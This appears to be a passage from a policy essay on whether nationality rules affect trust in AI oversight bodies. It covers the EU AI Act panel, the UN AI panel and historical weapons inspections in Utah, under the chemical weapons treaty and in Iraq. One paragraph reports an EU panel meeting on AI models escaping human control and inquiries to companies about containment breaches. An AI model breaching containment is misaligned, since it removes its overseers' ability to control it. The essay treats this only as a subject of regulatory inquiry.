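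OpenAI has good reason to accept assessors it helped choose, but its role in choosing them makes outside researchers trust the arrangement less. Other countries might likewise have less trust in inspectors picked by the host government. Apollo's terms partly address this problem. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. An international inspectorate could similarly publish a record of each time a host rejected an inspector or kept one out of an interview. The host would keep its veto, but other countries could see how it was used.

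## Nationality rules on the AI panels of the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union limits by law how many foreigners may sit on the expert panel that helps it enforce the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force in August 2024. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out who may join the panel and what members may do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued the regulation, and its AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

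### The four-fifths rule

The EU's Scientific Panel can have up to 60 members. At least four-fifths must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the 27 EU states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A full panel can therefore include at most 12 people who are not EEA nationals.

Each of the 30 EEA countries should also have between one and three members. One member each would fill 30 of the 48 seats, leaving 18 for the Commission to fill more freely. The Commission can depart from this rule when a country has no suitable applicant, or when following it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. The four-fifths rule has no such exception, so if good European candidates ran out, the Commission would have to leave seats empty rather than let outsiders make up more than one-fifth of the panel.

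The Commission appointed a full panel in June 2026. The European Commission publishes each member's nationality, which gives the following count.

| Members per country | Countries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | The other 14 EU countries, Iceland, Norway | 16 |
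| From outside the EEA | Canada 2, United Kingdom 2, United States 2, Australia 1, China 1, Egypt 1, Switzerland 1, Ukraine 1 | 11 |

EEA nationals hold 49 of the 60 seats, or 82%, so the Commission could have appointed one more person from outside the EEA. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country with no national on the panel.

Whether the EU panel is internationally staffed depends on who counts as foreign. If the host is the EU as a whole, fewer than a fifth of the 60 members are foreign. A Maltese minister would count 59 foreigners, and an American company would count 58. EU law treats Swedes and Greeks as insiders in each other's countries, but their fellow citizens may not always agree.

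### What the panel can do

The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office about risks from a general-purpose model. Members can start one on their own initiative, but it needs the support of a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. The AI Office then has two weeks to process the complete alert and decides whether to act on it or close it. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the authorities can at that point demand documents, evaluate the model, order the company to correct a breach, or make it restrict or withdraw the model. The panel itself has none of these powers.

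Members can also ask for a company's documents. The rapporteur, the member who leads a task, must make the request, and a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must authorise it. The AI Office checks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and gives reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission demands the documents from the company. Only the rapporteur and the task's other contributors may read the reply, and the AI Office can still withhold the reply if it foresees a security risk.

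The Commission may also appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. This role comes closest to inspection by foreigners, since the regulation does not limit it to EEA nationals. In principle, a Canadian or Chinese expert could test an American model with the Commission's authority.

The Commission has several ways to prevent that without mentioning nationality. It chooses the panel's members and considers "security concerns" as well as expertise when assigning them to tasks. It also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, and pays experts only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare an unrequested alert can have their travel costs refunded but are not paid for the work.

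Nationality plays no part in the voting. The 49 EEA nationals could pass or block anything on their own, but the 11 members from outside the EEA would need other members' votes to authorise a request for documents. So would the members from any single EU country, who never number more than three. Some of the courts and selection panels in later sections, by contrast, gave their foreign members a decisive vote.

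The panel has already had some influence on how the EU deals with American companies. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about models escaping human control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the experts then contributed questions to the information requests the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether it affected the EU and what the companies changed as a result.

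Sending the panel's questions through the Commission probably makes acceptance easier. A company that might object to answering an Egyptian or Chinese academic gets the question from a regulator that can fine it, so its reply shows that it complies with the regulator but not that it accepts the panel.

### Citizenship at the AI Office

The AI Office has a stricter rule for its own staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts for 2027 to strengthen enforcement of the Act, and requires applicants to be EU citizens. This excludes Norwegians and Icelanders, who count towards the four-fifths on the Scientific Panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring* shows the same condition in the Office's first call for staff, in March 2024.

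The EU lets foreigners advise but keeps the posts with enforcement powers for its own citizens. This is one way to deal with scarce expertise, because a foreigner can supply the technical judgement while a citizen makes the decision and answers for it. It works only if the citizens understand the advice well enough to know when to reject it, so the AI Office still needs good technical staff.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the citizenship rule and pressure to balance 27 nationalities had slowed recruitment and shrunk the pool of candidates. At the time, the Office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was "very small",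 and that many of these people move to the United States for higher pay or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The pressure for national balance appears to be informal. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required it and suspected "an implicit political desire" instead. Consistent with this, a general recruitment notice from the European Commission (2026) encourages applicants from 14 under-represented countries, including Germany and Poland, but reserves no posts for any nationality. Gardhouse and colleagues also list national balance among the obstacles to hiring, but they cite Transformer for it, so the evidence comes from one piece of reporting.

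Britain's AISI is an imperfect comparison. It advertises that it can take "nearly all nationalities" for many technical roles, and in August 2025 it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, compared with somewhat more than 125 staff at the AI Office. But AISI also pays better. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical roles at $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office. According to Transformer, AISI also started with more than twice the AI Office's budget and was free of much of the usual civil service procedure.

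Any of these differences could explain AISI's faster growth. At least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, but they can't have left because of the citizenship rule, since they already had the jobs. The rule must exclude some good candidates, though nobody has measured how many. Even without the rule, the Office would still offer British and American engineers the same salary that European engineers turn down.

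### The arguments over the quota

The Commission said it wanted "fair geographical representation" among the EEA countries, and some members from elsewhere to bring diverse perspectives. It did not explain why it set the threshold for members from EEA countries at four-fifths.

The best argument for a quota is probably that a government may find it easier to act on advice from a panel that includes one of its citizens. Member states share the enforcement of the AI Act with the Commission, and their market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether products are safe and lawful, can ask the panel for help. A member from the country can also explain its language and institutions to the rest of the panel. If the panel issued an alert about a model that a government was keen to promote, having a citizen on the panel would make it harder for that government to describe the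 alert as the work of outsiders.

This kind of ownership has limits. The experts serve in a personal capacity and must act independently, so they do not represent their governments. Ministers who expected their national to defend the country's AI industry would be disappointed and might value the seat less. It is also unclear whether citizens of a country with one member in 60 would feel that the panel was theirs, or would know that it existed.

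One objection to the quota is that it shrinks the pool of experts. The panel as appointed gives this objection only weak support. The Commission filled all 60 seats but gave foreigners only 11 of the 12 open to them, so the limit does not seem to have kept out any foreigner it was determined to appoint. The limit may still have discouraged foreigners from applying. The guarantee of a seat for each country could also have kept out stronger candidates, since 16 countries have exactly one member and some of those members might have lost an open contest. Testing this would require comparing them with the rejected applicants. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the names of the experts it appoints, but not the names on the reserve list.

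The quota also does less harm on the panel than the citizenship rule does at the AI Office. The quota depends on nationality rather than residence, and the panel holds some meetings online, so a German who works in California can join without giving up the job there. The same person would have to move to Brussels to work for the AI Office, initially on a one-year contract.

An expert's employer may matter to outsiders as much as nationality does. Panel members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. Companies can take part in a separate Advisory Forum, which The Brussels Times reports also includes academics and civil society groups. An American company could therefore complain that the panel has few Americans and nobody from the industry, while a European critic of the industry would see the lack of industry members as a strength.

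### The UN panel

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI has no host jurisdiction, so its rules do not distinguish between insiders and foreigners. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The panel cannot demand anything from a company. Its main task is an annual summary of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and leave out military AI.

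The UN allows a single country at most two of its panel's 40 members and the EU allows three of 60, so both cap a country's share at 5%. The EU also guarantees a majority to EEA nationals, while the UN has no such guarantee for any group. For the United States or China, at least 38 of the UN panel's 40 experts therefore come from other countries.

Governments changed the cap during the negotiations. The United Nations (2025) draft of June allowed two members per nationality, the United Nations (2025) draft of 17 July replaced this with a limit of two per affiliation, and the final text includes both limits. The June draft also provided for "due consideration" of governments' nominees. The July draft left this out, and the final text restored it.

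These changes followed a dispute about independence. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, recalls that developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in choosing the experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. He argues that a panel needs both political legitimacy, which governments grant to bodies that respond to their concerns, and scientific credibility, which depends on independence from governments. A nationality cap supports legitimacy without much harm to credibility, provided that the experts do not act as delegates. Nomination by governments is riskier, because other countries may assume that nominees speak for the governments that chose them.

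The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates. Three bodies within the UN system had reviewed the candidates, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The General Assembly appointed all 40 in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions (Tunisia and Ukraine). The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

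The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind". Newsday also quotes her complaining that authoritarian regimes might influence such international bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way". Two of the members were American professors, the most the rules allow, and two were Chinese. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* shows that Germany also had two.

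The UN panel can only write reports, and two of its 40 members are American, the maximum allowed, but this did not win over the American government. Two members may have been too few to make a difference, though an administration that denies the UN any role in governing AI would presumably have objected even if the panel had included ten Americans.

Six months earlier, in August 2025, the United States had let the UN General Assembly adopt the panel's founding resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows that American diplomats requested a vote the same day on a text about the UN's cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, so they could have requested one on the panel too. The names on the list may have changed their position, since the delegate objected to the panel "as currently constituted",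 but American policy towards the UN may also have hardened in the meantime. She attacked both the selection of members and the mandate, so her statement does not show which explanation is right.

Ukraine's objection was narrower. It supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, whom its delegate linked to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject one and accept the rest. A right to refuse individuals would have solved Ukraine's problem, but if all 193 members had that right, few experts from any country with enemies would be appointed. The UN's record gives no reason for the votes of Paraguay and Tunisia.

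The UN is more lenient than the EU about panel members' links to companies. UN members must disclose conflicts of interest, but they may work for an AI developer. Oweke counts four of the 40 whose main job is at a big American technology company. A government worried about American influence would therefore learn little from the fact that two members are American citizens.

The vote is evidence only of governments' views. Neither the UN's records nor Oweke's article contains a survey of whether companies or the public accept the UN panel, and the Commission's publications on its own panel and staff contain no such survey either. Claims that a nationality rule makes these bodies more acceptable therefore rest on argument and on what diplomats have said.

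### The organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has its headquarters in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system, with Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the founders. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam also signed on 31 July 2026, after the ceremony on 16 July.

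Little is public about who will work at WAICO. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance. The founders may therefore have signed before anyone had decided how many of the staff would be Chinese. Other members could easily mistake a secretariat in Shanghai with mostly Chinese staff for a branch of the host government.

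It would reveal less about whether China accepts foreign oversight. In an interview with Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Sam Daws of Oxford University's AI governance programme expected the organisation to help countries build AI capacity, set standards and adopt the technology. This work does not require foreigners to inspect Chinese laboratories. Daws added that political support for a new international agency to evaluate frontier models before release "remains limited", though he saw some scope for an independent body to monitor the risks of models already in use.

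## Foreign weapons inspectors in the United States

In 2026 the White House objected to British officials testing American AI models, although the companies had invited them. From 1988 the United States let Soviet officers check vehicles leaving an American rocket plant, and it later gave international chemical weapons inspectors a legal right to enter private factories. Congress and the public had reasons to distrust both groups, and the terms of their access show what the United States demanded in return.

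### At the factory gates

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned a whole class of missiles, including the Soviet SS-20, so each side needed to know that the other had stopped making them. This was difficult to verify at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals, where a factory that had assembled the SS-20 still assembled the SS-25. The SS-25 was permitted, but it had a similar first stage and left the factory in a similar railway car.

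The negotiators chose portal monitoring, in which inspectors watch a plant's gates. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspection agency's official history, sets out the rules. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not go inside the plant. At the Soviet plant in Votkinsk, the Americans X-rayed railway cars to measure the missiles in them, while the Soviet inspectors in Utah used measuring sticks. The Americans could also have a canister opened eight times a year.

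The Utah plant, in Magna, belonged to a private company, Hercules. The plant had stopped making motors for the banned Pershing II missile in 1987 but still made other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates each week. Hercules gave all its employees security training. Shortly before the inspectors came, the head of the American inspection agency praised the company for its "cooperation", though this followed "a difficult start", according to the Federation of American Scientists chapter on the preparations.

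The American inspectors lived in a compound next to the Votkinsk factory. The Soviet inspectors lived about eight miles from the factory they monitored, in a new $1.6 million apartment complex in West Jordan with a swimming pool, spa and tennis court. The host country built the housing and the inspecting country paid for it, so people in Utah could not complain that American taxpayers were paying for Soviet officers' comfort.

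American escorts watched every inspection, confirmed the measurements, and drove the inspectors to public events. The inspectors were not allowed to visit private homes, and at first they had to stay within 31 miles of their compound. These rules were meant to prevent spying, but they probably also made the inspectors easier to accept, since worried neighbours knew that an American official was always nearby.

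### The welcome in Utah

Orrin Hatch, a senator for Utah, had predicted that the inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, and he worried about the defence companies within their 31-mile zone. American officials feared that a clever inspector might build an eavesdropping device from parts bought at the local Radio Shack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*.

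Magna seemed calmer. Time described the town as "unfazed" before the inspectors arrived. When they landed on 2 July 1988, 13 cheering schoolchildren met them with a banner, and local children had folded 1,000 paper cranes for them. The president of a school parent-teacher association told the local paper she wanted children to understand that "Russians are people too" (Deseret News' *Utah welcomes Soviet inspectors*). Service clubs, community groups and businesses then sent invitations, and the Soviet team chief decided which to accept. Sports events were especially popular. The Utah State Historical Society's *The United States On-Site Inspection Agency Records, 1988-1992* (2000) lists ten folders of correspondence about the inspectors' civic and social activities.

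The last team left in May 2001. By then the United States was letting the inspectors visit national parks across Utah with an escort, and Hatch had come to accept the inspections. He told the Deseret News that the inspectors' work had shown that "the ultimate measure of any treaty is verification" (*Work done 151 Russian inspectors to go home*).

This is good evidence that many people in Utah welcomed the inspectors, and weaker evidence that most did. People who disliked them had little reason to go to the airport or write to the inspection agency, and much of the record comes from that agency, which wanted the arrangement to succeed. The managers' views are also hard to determine. When the inspectors left, a spokesman for Alliant Techsystems, which then ran the plant, declined to comment.

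The inspectors also posed little threat to local jobs, because the plant had already stopped making the only product they were looking for. An AI inspector whose report could delay a company's most profitable model should expect a less friendly reception.

### The Senate's terms for chemical inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors more access than the INF Treaty did, because they can enter the plants, many of which belong to private companies. The inspectors work for the OPCW, so the host country receives international civil servants instead of a rival's officers.

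The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said that the resolution contained 28 conditions and that senators and his administration had spent months preparing it together. In the previous Congress, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had recommended approval with seven conditions and 11 declarations in *Senate Executive Report 104-33*.

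Several conditions concerned money and the OPCW's conduct. According to the U.S. Senate (1997), the United States would withhold half its regular contribution after the first year unless the OPCW had an independent office to audit it, including its handling of confidential information. Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 51* adds that the Senate capped the contribution at $25 million a year until 2000, with some exceptions, and provided for withholding money after breaches of confidentiality. Depending on a host country for funds gives an oversight body a strong reason to keep that country's secrets, but also a reason to avoid offending it.

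Congress then passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998. The table combines the Act's rules, as they stand in the U.S. Code, with the promises Clinton made to Congress in the White House's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use of Chemical Weapons* (1997).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Named inspectors | The president may object to an individual. He must give great weight to links with terrorism, acts that would be a felony under US law, and risks to national security or "economic well-being". No court may review the objection. |
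| Routine inspections | The government first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, it needs an administrative search warrant. |
| Challenge inspections, made at another country's request | The government again asks for consent. If the owner refuses, it needs a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. The warrant identifies the inspectors. |
| Samples | The owner decides who takes the sample. No sample may leave the United States for analysis. |
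| National security | The president may refuse an inspection of any facility if it may threaten national security interests. |

"Economic well-being" is a broad ground for rejecting an inspector. It could cover someone who recently worked for a foreign competitor, which is a reasonable worry, but also almost any specialist from a country that sells chemicals.

An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accompanies each inspection team, except at sites that destroy chemical weapons. The Act also bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from accompanying the team. Congress presumably expected that companies with no chemical weapons to hide might worry less about the foreign inspectors than about being fined by these agencies for a violation such as a leaking drum.

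Owners have other protections. The government must normally notify them within six hours of hearing from the OPCW, and the notice includes the inspectors' names and titles. Some sites have a facility agreement that lists what inspectors may and may not examine. Owners can help prepare for negotiating these agreements, and they can still withhold consent when an agreement exists (U.S. Code). Inspectors cannot see data on research, patents, prices, finances or personnel unless the Convention requires it. This restriction works tolerably well for finding out whether a plant makes nerve gas, but an inspector of AI models who could not see research data would often be unable to judge what a model can do.

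Roger Pilon of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had told senators that the treaty would impose "massive compliance costs" on American firms. Clinton certified that the treaty's limits on the most dangerous chemicals were not significantly harming the chemical, biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries. Neither statement is evidence of what the companies thought of being inspected. Clinton certified this before the OPCW existed, when nobody had yet inspected an American plant under the treaty.

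The Act requires the president to report to Congress each year on inspections, including how many took place (U.S. Code). Those counts would show whether inspectors came, but judging whether managers accepted them would also require data on how often owners refused consent and how often a president rejected an inspector or closed a site.

### Whether foreigners may search an American company

Pilon's main objections were constitutional, and he drew heavily on an analysis by the law professor John Yoo. The first concerned the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The authorities usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. The Supreme Court makes an exception for heavily regulated industries if the law gives owners notice and limits officials' discretion. Yoo argued that the planned inspections of private companies failed three of the Court's five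 tests for this exception. Pilon thought the exception itself was wrong. The same objections would have applied to American inspectors without a warrant.

The second objection was that the inspectors would be foreigners. The constitution's Appointments Clause governs who may appoint federal officials. Yoo inferred from it that anyone who exercises federal power must ultimately answer to the American people, and that employees of another government or an international organisation therefore cannot carry out searches under federal law. Pilon added that the people had never given Congress any power to hand over to foreign officials.

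Pilon quotes one supporter of the treaty, Professor Kellman, who expected courts to tolerate more intrusion because the inspections were meant mainly to verify that nobody was making weapons, and only secondarily to punish anyone. Edward Tanzman, Kellman's co-author and another supporter, suggested that Congress bar owners from blocking an inspection in court but let them claim damages afterwards if it turned out to be unconstitutional. Pilon answered that an intrusive search without a warrant violates rights whether or not a prosecution or a payment follows.

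Tanzman's plan would keep inspections on schedule, but it offers little to a company whose main asset is a secret. An AI company whose model weights leaked during an unlawful inspection could win damages and still lose its lead over competitors.

The final Act required a warrant if the owner refuses consent. Rotunda, in an article that Justia put online in 2017, complains that neither the treaty nor its implementing law requires inspectors to seek one. That is not true of the Act as passed, so he may have been writing about an earlier draft.

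Yoo himself had proposed warrants from a federal judicial officer as a way to fix the Appointments Clause problem. Under the Act, the foreign inspectors need a warrant from an American judge if the owner objects, and the US National Authority, the government office responsible for the treaty, must also authorise every inspection. These requirements will not satisfy someone who believes that foreigners should never search an American company, but they give a judge who is mainly concerned about accountability less reason to object. An AI inspectorate could copy the arrangement fairly easily.

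### The price of the exceptions

Senators who wanted the treaty could argue that the exceptions got it through. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, which was 67 that day, so the treaty would have failed if eight of its 74 supporters had changed sides. Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation the day before the vote, claimed that opponents had shifted a debate that once seemed headed for approval. At least eight supporters would plausibly have voted no without the warrants or the presidential veto, though the vote count can't prove it.

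The Cato Institute's *Constitutional problems enforcing Biological Weapons Convention* raised much the same objections to a proposed enforcement protocol for that treaty. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method because of concerns about proprietary information. The biological treaty still has no inspectorate, while the chemical one has inspectors who work under American exceptions. But an article in War on the Rocks notes that the biological talks also broke down over biodefence and export controls, so a few more protections for companies might not have saved them.

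The argument against the exceptions is that every other country can demand them too. A government with a secret weapons plant could cite the American law to refuse inspectors. Pilon, who opposed the treaty, raised this problem before the Act existed. He said that if Americans protected themselves with warrants, the same rule "by parity of application" could make inspections elsewhere ineffective. The exceptions also fit poorly with the Senate's own resolution, which declared the treaty to be in America's interest only if every member complied strictly. The Act later let the president turn inspectors away.

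Some of the exceptions weaken inspections much more than others. An FBI escort hardly hinders the inspectors. The ban on exporting samples makes the results less independent, but chemists can still test the samples in the United States. The criminal warrant is more troublesome, because a judge may find the evidence too weak, and the United States would then be obliged to give the OPCW an inspection that its own court had blocked. The national security refusal is the most serious, because challenge inspections exist for the sites that a host least wants others to see, and those are the sites a president is most likely to protect.

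The United States also has a national security exclusion in its Additional Protocol with the IAEA. An Additional Protocol supplements a country's basic nuclear inspection agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that these protocols extend inspections to certain non-nuclear facilities and make it politically easier to investigate a suspected secret site. The nuclear exclusion probably weakens verification less than the chemical one. The United States has promised to have no chemical weapons, so a closed chemical site could hide a breach, whereas the main nuclear treaty allows it to keep nuclear weapons and its secret nuclear sites are expected. The exclusion still sets a bad example for countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

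A similar national security exemption in an AI treaty could leave very little to inspect. Most chemical plants have nothing to do with national security, but a future president could claim that any frontier AI laboratory does. In June 2026, the US government cited national security to restrict a model that Anthropic had just released to the public. Escorts, warrants and local testing would be safer concessions, because they slow or narrow an inspection without letting the host country cancel it.

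### What the United States got in return

Soviet inspectors were in Magna because the United States had offered the Utah plant "for reasons of reciprocity", according to the official history, in return for American inspectors' access to Votkinsk. No American factory posed the problem of telling an SS-20 from an SS-25, as Votkinsk did. Under the treaty, both countries would lose the right to monitor the plant gates if, after the first two years, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling missiles that resembled the banned ones.

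Reciprocity also affected daily life, since each side could expect the other to match any petty restriction it imposed. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders often flew to Magna to see it for themselves when they were back in the United States (Federation of American Scientists).

Equal inspection rights also gave the Americans more sites to inspect, so even a senator who disliked having Soviet officers in Utah could see that the United States was getting the better of the exchange. In the first two months, American teams were due to visit 133 Soviet sites while Soviet teams visited 26 American ones. The gap was smaller later, when the Federation of American Scientists recorded 452 American inspections and 270 foreign teams escorted around American sites at home and in western Europe.

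Wasil, Barnett and colleagues recount how Russia halted inspections under New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. The United States responded in June 2023 by revoking the Russian inspectors' visas. American consent to inspections had evidently depended on getting access in return, although the two countries were by then also at odds over the war in Ukraine.

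Reciprocity is less visible in the chemical treaty than in the INF Treaty. A factory owner in Ohio admits inspectors from the OPCW, and in return the OPCW inspects factories in other countries, but the United States sends no team of its own. This may be why the Senate wanted so many safeguards, but another possible reason is that OPCW inspectors go inside the fence, while the Soviet inspectors stayed outside it. Because the INF arrangement was both more reciprocal and less intrusive, comparing the two treaties can't establish which difference mattered more.

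An AI treaty would probably reverse the balance that made the INF exchange attractive. The United States hosts most of the leading companies, so equal inspection rights would send more foreigners to American laboratories than Americans to foreign ones. China is the obvious partner for an exchange because it also has advanced laboratories. The War on the Rocks article argues that a country behind in the race might welcome mutual monitoring, but that the leader would have little reason to join if it expected to stay ahead permanently.

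Baker is more hopeful, provided that governments prepare. Like Belfield, he points out that nuclear inspection began modestly. He adds that the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for the more important long-range ones, and that states allowed inspectors physically close to nuclear secrets. An AI agreement could therefore begin with modest checks that a suspicious Congress might tolerate.

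Watching the gates would be one such check, but it would reveal much less about AI than it did about missiles. A missile stage has to leave the factory on a truck or a train, but a trained model can be sent out over a cable. Inspectors outside a data centre could count the chips going in and out but not learn what they were computing. Baker proposes learning this through checks built into the chips, similar to the remote ones that Belfield proposes, though engineers still have to make them secure and affordable.

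## Weapons inspectors in Iraq and Iran

The United States negotiated the terms on which it admitted foreign inspectors, but Iraq had to admit them because it lost the 1991 Gulf War. The ceasefire obliged Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its long-range missiles. The UN Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iran has been under IAEA inspection since 1974, under an agreement it signed itself. Both governments later barred inspectors of particular nationalities. Both also obstructed inspections in ways unrelated to nationality, so working out how much the staffing mattered takes some care.

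### UNSCOM's borrowed experts

Governments lent UNSCOM its arms and intelligence experts and kept paying them, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group. Many of these experts worked for defence ministries. The British defence secretary estimated that about 220 of his ministry's personnel had served with UNSCOM since 1991 (Hansard, 1999). Some of the commissioners who supervised the work had similar employers. Paul Hatt, for example, was a commissioner for about three years while he held a senior post in the defence ministry of a permanent member of the Security Council (Hatt, 2001, *Misunderestimated Arms Control*). Iraqi officials could reasonably have assumed that such people would tell their employers what they had seen.

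UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, said at a press conference in November 1997 that the commission had 180 staff of 35 nationalities across New York, Baghdad and Bahrain, according to the United Nations (1997) summary.

| Nationality | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Chile | 22% |
| United States | 14% |
| United Kingdom | 11% |
| New Zealand | 9% |
| Iraq | 6% |
| Australia | 5% |
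| The other 29 nationalities (calculated) | 33% |

Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, claimed that about 32% of the personnel were American, according to the news agency IPS. Butler asked whether the Iraqis had counted individuals, inspections, or each time someone entered the country, and added that he didn't care. But the method of counting matters, because his own figure of 14% included American bookkeepers in New York who never went near an Iraqi weapons site. In January 1998 Iraq complained about a new team of 16 inspectors. According to Hansard (1998), a British minister confirmed that nine were American and five British. Butler's figure could be accurate for the whole organisation even though the guards at an Iraqi gate met a team that was more than half American. A future AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it balanced nationalities across its whole staff but sent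 mostly Americans to the sensitive sites.

UNSCOM also employed about 11 Iraqis, by Butler's figures. When a reporter asked whether they were under tremendous pressure from their government, Butler said he thought they were happy to have a job and that he didn't want to cause them trouble by drawing attention to them. Aziz complained of American domination despite their presence.

### The expulsion of the Americans

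On 29 October 1997 Aziz wrote to Butler that Iraq would keep cooperating with UNSCOM provided that no American took part in its activities inside Iraq (Government of Iraq, 1997). Iraq would stop dealing with the Americans at one o'clock the next morning, and they had a week to leave. Aziz argued that the American government was hostile to Iraq, and that the UN would never lift its trade embargo while the United States had so much influence over the inspectors. The complaint was coherent, though self-interested, because the embargo could not end until UNSCOM had confirmed Iraq's disarmament.

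Butler called nationality a "red herring", arguing that honest scientists from any country would reach the same conclusions from the same data. This is a good answer to the claim of biased findings, but it doesn't address the fear that inspectors were passing on what they saw. He also mocked Iraq's list of Americans to expel, which included British, Canadian and Danish staff. Aziz had described one inspector, Scott Ritter, as a US Army intelligence colonel, when he was a retired Marine major. UNSCOM had recruited Ritter and a Russian colleague because both had helped to verify the INF Treaty. Few people had such experience, and Butler agreed with a reporter that the mission would probably be impossible without Americans.

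On 12 November the Security Council condemned Iraq's conditions and imposed a travel ban on the officials responsible. The next day Iraq ordered the Americans to leave immediately, and Butler withdrew most of the other staff too, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM* chronology. He considered it out of the question to continue without the Americans. Continuing would have kept some inspectors in the country, but also shown every host that it could choose its inspectors' nationalities. Butler admitted that, meanwhile, nobody could check what Iraq was doing with its biological equipment.

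A week later he was more flexible and told UNSCOM's commissioners that the teams could include more nationalities, according to IPS's *U.N. Seeks Diversity for Weapons Monitors in Iraq* (1997). The Security Council was divided over Iraq, and the Acronym Institute reports that the British ambassador accused some colleagues of thinking that "oil runs thicker than blood". A wider mix of inspectors might have reassured governments on the Council even if it did not reassure Iraq's government.

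Major Eric Holwitt, an Air Force biochemist and one of the expelled Americans, thought nationality was a pretext. Purificato's *Too close for comfort?* reports that he believed Iraq acted because inspectors were getting close to hidden chemical or biological weapons. Holwitt had no inside knowledge of the decision, and later evidence counts against his view. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

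Even so, Iraq was resisting more than just the American inspectors. Butler said that the number of sites it classed as sensitive seemed to be growing, which would restrict inspectors of any nationality. Aziz also claimed that Iraq had disposed of all its banned weapons by 1992, although Iraq had given UNSCOM a new declaration on biological weapons only weeks before he made the claim.

### Spying through the inspections

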